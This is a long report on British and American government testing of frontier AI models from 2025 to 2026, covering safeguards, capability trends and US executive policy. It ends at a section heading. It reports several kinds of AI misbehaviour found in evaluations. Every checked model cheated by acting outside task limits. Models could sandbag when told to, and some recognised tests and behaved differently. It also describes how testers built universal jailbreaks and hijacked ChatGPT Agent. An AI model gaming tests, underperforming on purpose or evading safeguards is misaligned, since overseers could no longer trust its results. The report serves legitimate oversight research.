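According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A two-week delay helps developers fix obvious faults, but anyone who downloads the weights can undo many of the repairs.

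### The latest gap between open and closed models

AISI treats the time between the release of a closed model and an open one of similar skill as a chance to prepare, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get comparable tools without safeguards. Several groups measured this gap in 2026. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, estimated that it had averaged four months for general ability since January. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported NIST's estimate for GLM-5.3, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, measured the same model in the autumn.

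| Open-weight model | Measured by | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May | General | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May | General | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July | General | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST, reported by The Straits Times | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, autumn | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

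The latest measurements put the best open-weight model four to seven months behind on hacking. NIST's and Barry's estimates for the same model differ by two or three months, so a change of a month or two from one report to the next means little. AISI's series is more informative because one team produced it. In that series, the gap was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and has since shrunk to 4–7 months.

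Some specific skills may spread faster. Anthropic, which sells closed models, reported in September that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. The House committees relied on a similar comparison when they concluded in November that nobody could still assume a six-month lead in cyber security. The same month, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the overall gap could grow to nine months, because American export controls had cut Chinese developers' access to chips and American companies had made their models harder to copy. That is a forecast, though Anthropic's newest model did lead the best Chinese one by 65 points to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index.

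No measurement can settle how large a lead is enough. Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, observed in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests had shown Chinese models behind for a year while people in Washington kept describing China as catching up. Qian worried that "get ahead first" would become a permanent argument against slowing AI development. People can use CAISI's reports to support that argument whatever the results, since they can treat a small gap as a reason to hurry and a large one as a lead to protect.

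### Retreat, narrowing or survival

Critics saw the new names as a retreat. AI Now (2025), an American research institute, read AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the systems' own security flaws could endanger the country. In his letter, Kyle described the partnership's purpose more modestly, as assessing what advanced AI can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. Carvao (2025) wrote in July that the American body's new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. A month earlier, Carvao had seen a continued commitment to standards, with more emphasis on security.

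British ministers saw the narrower remit as a gain in clarity. There is a good practical case for this view, because classified knowledge helps a government test for weapons and hacking skills but not judge whether a hiring tool is biased. But bias is no less harmful when another office deals with it, and the programmes Kyle named do not provide a team with AISI's access to unreleased models.

Others thought renaming the institute had saved its work. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. MeriTalk also took Lutnick's announcement to mean that he was not abandoning safety concerns.

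Later events mostly support them. In 2026, American companies still gave CAISI versions of their models with filters and other outer safeguards switched off, and CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that May. The two institutes were still working together after both had changed their names, as their joint test of Kimi K3 shows. No one can know whether an openly safety-minded institute would have survived under Trump, but the administration had already scrapped the executive order and kept the testers. The tradeoff was that CAISI's mandate includes opposing foreign regulation, which could easily mean opposing another government's law that requires American companies to submit their models for testing.

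## What sustained testing found, and what limits it (2025 to early 2026)

The institutes' testing became more thorough in 2025, while ministers were rewriting their mandates. In the joint tests of 2024, the institutes had examined each model once, for a limited period before its launch. By the summer of 2025, AISI and CAISI were repeatedly attacking Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards as the companies rebuilt them. On 12 September, both companies published accounts of the government testers' findings and the resulting fixes.

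### From single tests to continuing work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a relationship that began with "initial consultations" and became a partnership in which the institutes had access at several stages of a model's development. At critical times the two sides were in touch every day. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar change. In May 2025, AISI started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and use websites, and the August release of GPT-5. The teams met about once a week.

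AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds in which AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked the new version. Repeated testing matters because a fix can fail or introduce a new vulnerability, which a single round would miss.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most assessments covered a system at a single point in time, and that developers often changed their systems without letting outsiders check the new version. They cited the two institutes' work with Anthropic and OpenAI as an example of unusually deep access.

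### What each kind of access lets a tester learn

The two companies listed what they had given the testers in some detail.

| Access | What it lets a tester learn | Who described giving it |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary product, with all its safeguards | What a real attacker would face, including gaps between parts that work well separately | Both |
| Prototypes of new safeguards | Weaknesses the developer can still remove before launch | Both |
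| Versions of the model with safeguards removed | What the model can do, and how good a successful attacker's answers would be | Both |
| The product with selected protections switched off | Which layer stops an attack, and how well the others would do without it | OpenAI; Anthropic supplied a range of versions from unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal documents, such as the detailed rules on forbidden requests | Where to look, and what the developer itself counts as a failure | Both; Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards and a record of known weaknesses |
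| Live scores from the filters, or the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor users | How close an attempt came to detection, and why | Anthropic (scores), OpenAI (reasoning) |

A model version without safeguards lets testers measure dangerous abilities directly and gives them a baseline for judging jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model gives a poor answer about a pathogen, the safeguards may have degraded the answer or the model may lack the knowledge. Testers can tell which by asking the version without safeguards the same question.

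Live scores mainly save testers time by showing whether the last change to an attack helped. An ordinary user learns only that a filter has blocked the request. Seeing the scores makes a short test much more productive, but it also means that the hours a tester needed are a poor guide to how long an outsider would take.

Brundage and colleagues sort access into four levels. "Black-box" testers see only a system's inputs and outputs. "Grey-box" testers also see part of what happens in between, such as a model's written reasoning, and "white-box" testers can inspect the weights and all the internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including documents, training data and versions without safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institutes substantial outside-the-box access and some grey-box access. Neither account mentions the weights, which the companies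 had refused to give British officials in 2023.

### What the testers found and the companies changed

The most striking discovery was a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent. CAISI received the product early to study how it worked, then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. Its staff then found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI model itself, which worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

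A conventional security test or a conventional test of the model might have missed this, since each flaw looked harmless on its own. CAISI found it after the launch, so the case is better evidence for continuing to test after release than for a single check before it.

AISI's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its rules. It also retrained some of its filters. Several problems came from how OpenAI had connected the parts of the product, which let harmful material pass in or out without any filter checking it. Testers with access only to the model itself could not have found these problems.

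Both institutes tested Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. They found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but one jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not close variants of it. The testers also built software that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

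These accounts partly resolve the doubt left by the joint tests of 2024, when NIST mentioned no changes by either company. A tester without a veto can evidently get problems fixed, at least when the developer wants them fixed. Making a filter harder to beat takes some money and engineering time. Neither account describes an institute asking a company to delay a major launch, which would cost far more.

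The companies chose what to disclose, and neither reported how many weaknesses remained. The governments confirmed the outline of these accounts but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and NIST (2025) credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements".

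OpenAI also reported that AISI judged the company's safeguards to have become substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI reasoned that a real attacker would probably have lost their account long before succeeding.

That is plausible, but the exercise did not test it, because OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts so that AISI could keep working. Brundage and colleagues made the general point that special treatment helps people test a model but spoils a test of how well a company polices its users. To learn whether the bans work, AISI would have to attack as an ordinary customer, perhaps with many accounts.

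### How fast abilities grew

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the institute's first public summary of two years of testing. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025 but does not name them. The figures in this table are AISI's own.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% completed, late 2023 | 50% on average |
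| Longest hacking task a model had an even chance of completing, by the time an expert would need | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the score of PhD-level scientists, 2022 | 60% above it |
| Simplified tasks needed for a model to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% completed, early 2023 | Over 60%, by two models |

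The biology percentages are relative to the scientists' score. The scientists scored 38% on these hard questions, so a model 60% above them scored about 0.38 × 1.6 = 61%. The copying tasks are simplified versions of the real steps, and models did better at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at later ones, such as keeping their access to a computer. AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world.

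One result comes closer to measuring actual risk because it concerns what people can do with a model. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities. For illustration, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of one to four), about 54% of the group with the model would have. This result covers written plans rather than laboratory work, but AISI added that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. It did not publish those studies in detail.

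The most quoted finding was that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled about every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows about 5.9-fold in a year, rather than 2.8-fold. Two models that AISI tested afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

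The estimate is based on a narrow set of hacking tasks, and AISI did not know whether the two newest models marked a faster trend. Even so, a minister planning around the December figure would have been using an outdated number within two months.

### Safeguards: from ten minutes to seven hours

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The forbidden information its jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as answers from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

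AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons and found that the newer one took roughly 40 times the effort to break. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and a jailbreak that nobody had used before. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

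The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as an increase "between model generations" and cited "huge strides". That reading is generous, because the comparison involved two unnamed systems in the category of misuse that companies defend against most heavily. AISI itself said that progress had been much more limited for some systems and for other kinds of misuse. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some very recent models.

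Stronger models were not reliably better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, and found that differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. It concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much work a company puts into them. A company with weak safeguards could therefore improve them, but nobody can infer the strength of a new model's protections from its general ability, so someone has to test them.

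A working day of expert effort is probably a real obstacle for a casual user, but a determined group can manage it. Once somebody has made a jailbreak, others can copy it until the developer notices. AISI accordingly claimed only that safeguards give defenders time before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

### Counting models and weaknesses

British officials also published totals, which are harder to interpret than the test scores. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's director, gave the same number in December. Both statements rely on AISI's own count. AISI said that it had received models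 before release "in some cases" but did not say how many, so the total cannot show how often it had access to a model before the public did.

Beaumont also reported "dozens of vulnerabilities" from the biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is consistent with OpenAI's count of more than a dozen. A separate exercise with Gray Swan, a security company, in which people attacked AI agents, produced a figure of 62,000. That figure probably reflects successful attacks more than separate flaws, because a crowd of attackers can exploit one weakness thousands of times. It therefore can't be meaningfully added to or compared with the biosecurity figure.

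### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Politico had singled out Google DeepMind as cooperative in 2024, but a year later the company was accused of breaking its word.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone "pre-release testing" and that a report was coming (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card*, Fortune, 2025). The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini said the card was missing because the release was "experimental". By then, Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

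The model card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. Google did not add a 17-page account of its evaluations until 28 April. That account described significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had signed for the Seoul summit. The activist group PauseAI organised their open letter and argued the case in a background paper. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported the letter's main charge, that Google had released the model without key safety information. The signatories also complained that Google had not disclosed whether AISI was among the outside testers.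 They asked for a firm timetable for future reports and a common-sense definition of deployment that would cover an "experimental" model open to the public.

Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Its spokesperson told TIME that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The company then acknowledged that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it.

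The complaint about disclosure is strong. Signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes took part in testing. Readers could not tell from the April documents whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calling the product "experimental" is also a poor excuse, because it was offered to so many people.

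Google shared its model with AISI late, but the Seoul text gave governments no right to test, so Google could withhold the model until launch and still comply. The delay fits less well with the loosely worded "early or priority access" that Sunak had announced in 2023. Nothing suggests that it endangered anyone. But Google's first reply would have led most people to think that AISI had checked the model during its development, and journalists learned otherwise only by pressing the company.

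Other companies had also been late. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not published a safety report when the letter appeared. PauseAI said it had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

Britain's arrangements became somewhat firmer afterwards. Beaumont wrote in December that AISI had begun a research partnership with Google DeepMind that included shared data and joint publications. He also said the government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all included commitments to work with AISI. He did not mention access to models before release when describing the Google partnership.

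### Short tests and hidden abilities

When a company shares its model early and testers find nothing alarming, the result is usually less reassuring than it sounds, partly because the testers had so little time. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often only days, while certification in aviation or nuclear power takes months. Testers lose some of that time to practical problems, such as strict limits on how many requests they can send. A developer may also update the model partway through testing, which can invalidate everything measured so far.

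Drawing out a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, takes time. In one experiment, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the software through which a leading model attempted hacking tasks. This raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model. AISI's best version of such software also needed only about 13% as much text as an unoptimised version to reach a 25% success rate, so an attacker with better software could get the same results with much less usage.

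AISI rarely has two weeks to spend on a model in this way. It acknowledged that it often cannot train models further, as a well-equipped attacker might, and that it does not use as much computing power as it could. Its scores may therefore underestimate what models can do. A failed task means only that the testers did not get the model to succeed with the tools and time they had.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. The tests can overestimate or underestimate either one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents are often less reliable at real work than their test scores suggest, and lists the gap among the field's persistent problems.

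Models can also earn high scores by exploiting a fault in the test. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried it. AISI defined cheating as taking an action outside the limits of the task. The rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. AISI cautioned that the word need not imply an intention to deceive. Even without that intention, a score can overstate a model's ability unless someone checks how the model earned it.

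### Models that recognise a test

Money can reduce the problems of limited time and poor tools. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is harder to deal with. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) shows how testers look for bad behaviour and how little they can conclude when they find none.

They wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A second AI model simulated the workplace by playing the user and inventing the results of the assistant's actions. The assistant's tasks included preparing training data to change the behaviour of another model, or its own. In each task, the assistant had chances to do the work badly on purpose.

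An AI grader flagged a small number of cases. Human reviewers read some of them and judged every one they read a false alarm, usually because the model had given a reasonable explanation for imperfect work. The team confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for instance with research meant to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, but they refused openly, which is awkward for researchers but visible to them.

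The team then checked whether the models could tell the simulation from reality. On ordinary programming tasks, they mostly could not. Shown a real session and a simulated one, the best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did much better on the sabotage tasks, because the subject matter revealed that it was a test. Although better software can make a simulated office more convincing, it cannot make the rare, high-stakes situations that worry the testers most look like everyday work.

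Some models raised the possibility of a test without any prompting:

| Model | Mentioned it without written reasoning | Mentioned it with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% of cases | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (early version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Many of the models mentioned that they might be in a test and then carried on as if the situation were real, so these figures do not show that the models behaved well only because they were suspicious. A low figure does not prove that a model had no suspicions, either. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but unlike with Anthropic's models, AISI could not read its full reasoning, so the zero is very weak evidence. How much testers can conclude from a clean result depends on what the developer lets them see.

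Souly and colleagues called their findings initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. They acknowledged that their method could miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident of escaping detection.

The same difficulty affects tests of ability, because a model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no case of a model writing that it intended to underperform, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. Its detection methods became less accurate on a long, complex task, where deliberate mistakes look much like honest ones.

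*Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended keeping models' reasoning readable to humans and giving outside testers standard, meaningful access. It also recommended stronger safeguards after release, which makes sense if pre-release tests are becoming less reliable. The first recommendation may be the hardest to follow, since AISI expects that more capable models may do complicated work while writing down fewer intermediate steps.

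### What 300 clean trials can show

Even a perfectly realistic test, on a model that suspects nothing, runs into a limit of simple arithmetic. Suppose that testers send a system 300 independent dangerous requests and its safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is

(1 − p)^300

For a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. So a system that fails once in every hundred requests would still pass the whole test about one time in 20. Statisticians commonly treat one in 20 as the point below which they rule a possibility out, which leads to a handy rule: after n trials without a failure, the true rate may still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Here,

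3 ÷ 300 = 1%

A 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

The rule also applies to AISI's search for sandbagging, which found no cases in 2,700 records. The true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 2,700, or about one in 900. This limit assumes that the records are independent and that the search would have caught every case, and AISI acknowledged that it might have missed some.

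The calculation is too optimistic for determined attackers because it assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, while attackers look for requests that get past the safeguards. Against a 1% failure rate, someone trying at random would have a 63% chance of at least one success within 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal and change their approach. If they find a universal jailbreak, the failure rate may be close to 100% for them and everyone they share it with.

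AISI took seven hours to find a universal jailbreak that defeated the system's safeguards on most of the requests they were meant to block. A tester who gave up after six hours might have reported that the system had no universal jailbreak. The time an expert needs to break a system is therefore a more useful measure than the share of attacks it blocks, provided that the expert is at least as good as the attackers the system will face.

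## Mythos, five company agreements and a classified test (April to September 2026)

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model to selected partners instead and launched Project Glasswing, a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Less than two months after the announcement, Trump, who had scrapped Biden's reporting rules on his first day back in office, signed an order inviting companies to let the government test such models early.

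### What AISI measured

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, so an outside measurement was valuable. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first used capture-the-flag challenges, similar to those in Cybench, that AISI sorts into four difficulty levels. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level challenge. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens.

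Such challenges test one skill at a time, but a real intruder must complete dozens of steps across several computers. AISI therefore also used "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The full attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the network, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had done it even once. It got through 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If every attempt has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

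1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

AISI's simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The model could therefore retry freely, but a real company might notice the first failure. The testers had also put the model inside the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to them. It could not say how the model would do against good defences. The model's results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more tokens might have got further.

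In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model. The newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, according to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Cooling Tower includes industrial control systems, but the April version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office network before it could show much skill with the industrial part.

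The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would give the newer one at least six of the nine successes in their 20 combined attempts about 18% of the time. The first successes on "Cooling Tower" make a real improvement more likely. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were by then too capable for AISI's tests, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI planned harder ranges with monitoring and defenders who respond in real time.

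Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their main evidence, that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it gave officials little comfort, because it meant that a second company had reached a similar level within weeks and that one company's restraint would not keep the capability from spreading.

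### Washington changes course

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president, held two meetings in the last week of April about the risks of models such as Mythos Preview, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of any model that federal, state or local governments use. The plan would have protected governments as customers without affecting sales to anyone else.

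The timing suggests that Mythos was the main cause of the change, and lawyers and reporters who followed the policy described it that way. When Lutnick rewrote the American institute's mandate in 2025, he told it to focus on "demonstrable risks". A model that takes over a simulated company in a test fits that description much better than the warnings about future systems at earlier summits. The government's own computers were also directly at risk.

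### The five agreements

On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, so five companies now had current agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms:

- CAISI can test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do joint research with the companies.
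- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Experts from other agencies can take part, and advise CAISI through the TRAINS taskforce.
- The agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

With classified testing, testers may no longer need the harmless stand-ins that AISI used for secret information. On a secure government system, they should be able to ask a model about the dangerous subject itself. NIST does not explain how a model would get onto such a system, which is a sensitive issue for companies that guard their weights closely.

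CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Like AISI's count of tested models, this total does not separate tests done before a model's release from those done after. One model can also account for several evaluations, and NIST does not name the models. NIST says the testing leads to voluntary product improvements. It also says the testing helps the government understand the state of international competition, a purpose the 2024 announcement did not include.

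Like the 2024 announcement, this one leaves open the testing time, the choice of models and what follows a serious finding. NIST presents some of this flexibility as an advantage because it lets both sides respond quickly to new AI abilities.

CAISI's leadership was unsettled around this time. One new director was removed after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* described Chris Fall, who spoke for the centre when it announced the agreements, as "newly appointed". This turnover is awkward for CAISI because it has no legal powers, so its access to unreleased models depends on companies trusting the people they share them with.

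### A signing called off

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cyber security on 21 May, according to *No Gate, Just Sharing*, a Tech Jacks Solutions briefing for compliance staff. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that he called off the signing after technology executives had already gathered at the White House for it. The Tech Jacks briefing also mentions lobbying calls by technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

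Trump said he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He said the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. CBS News noted that the White House never released the draft he had been expected to sign, so outsiders cannot compare it line by line with the final order. The best-documented change is to the time for testing, which the final order sets at up to 30 days. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analyses, reported that this replaced a 90-day review officials had been considering.

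Trump's concern about delay has some basis, since holding back an American model for three months could use up half or more of its lead in hacking over the best Chinese open-weight models, at least among released models. But a review delays only the release, so the developer can keep training its next model in the meantime, and American agencies could already be using the current one to find flaws in their own systems. A shorter review also gives testers less time to discover what a model can do.

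### Executive Order 14409 step by step

Trump signed the revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a five-stage procedure.

Under Trump's order, officials would develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". Biden's order had used a published threshold for computing power, so developers could calculate before training began whether a model would exceed it. Testing what a model can do is a more direct measure of the danger, but the result is harder to predict.

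The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The Commerce Department is not on that list. The head of NIST, Commerce's standards agency, consults on the design of the overall scheme, but the order never mentions CAISI.

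A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The agencies must accept suitable rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and how they use the model.

The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, organisations that will get the model early, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools.

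The developer then decides when to sell or publish the model for general release. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit.

The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, although several accounts describe it as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners can then have the model to themselves. A hypothetical case illustrates the difference: a developer wants its partners to have a new model on 15 October.

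| Date | What happens | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The developer asks whether its unfinished model is covered | Nothing; asking is voluntary |
| 11 September | The NSA director decides that it is | No deadline for a decision |
| 15 September | Government testers receive the model | At most 30 days before the partners do |
| 15 October | Trusted partners receive it | The developer plans the date |
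| 5 November | Everyone else can use it | No minimum or maximum wait |

The process takes 65 days from the developer's first question to general release, and the order limits only 30 of them. With a 90-day window ending at the same point, the testers would have needed the model by 17 July, more than six weeks before the developer asked its question. The developer could shorten the process by offering the testers one week, or skip it altogether.

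Thirty days would be long compared with earlier tests, and would give testers enough time to adapt their software to a new model. But a model may still change after the designation or during the 30 days, and the order does not require another review if it does.

The order also does not specify what happens if testers find a serious danger on day 29. They can warn the developer and try to agree on a smaller group of partners or a later release. If the developer refuses, officials would need some other legal power to stop it. Within two weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department used such a power when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This supports Mondaq's suggestion that a voluntary review might become close to mandatory in practice.

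Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. It complements the early access, because a model that finds thousands of flaws helps defenders only if someone checks them and gets the important ones repaired first. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported concerns that a single platform listing many unrepaired flaws could become a target, and doubts that the team handling the reports could keep up with them.

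### A review that began before its rules

Government reviews went ahead before the framework was in place. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a hacking-focused model.

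The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The benchmark and threshold were classified. The framework itself was not, but an official said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

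The next day, officials briefed companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Reports differed on how much the leading developers already knew. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had yet to see the details. Both could be true if the draft differed from the final text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the terms, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. That uncertainty affects Britain, whose AISI had been testing American models with CAISI since 2024.

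In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, so the pause either ended quickly or did not apply to Chinese models.

### Still secret in November

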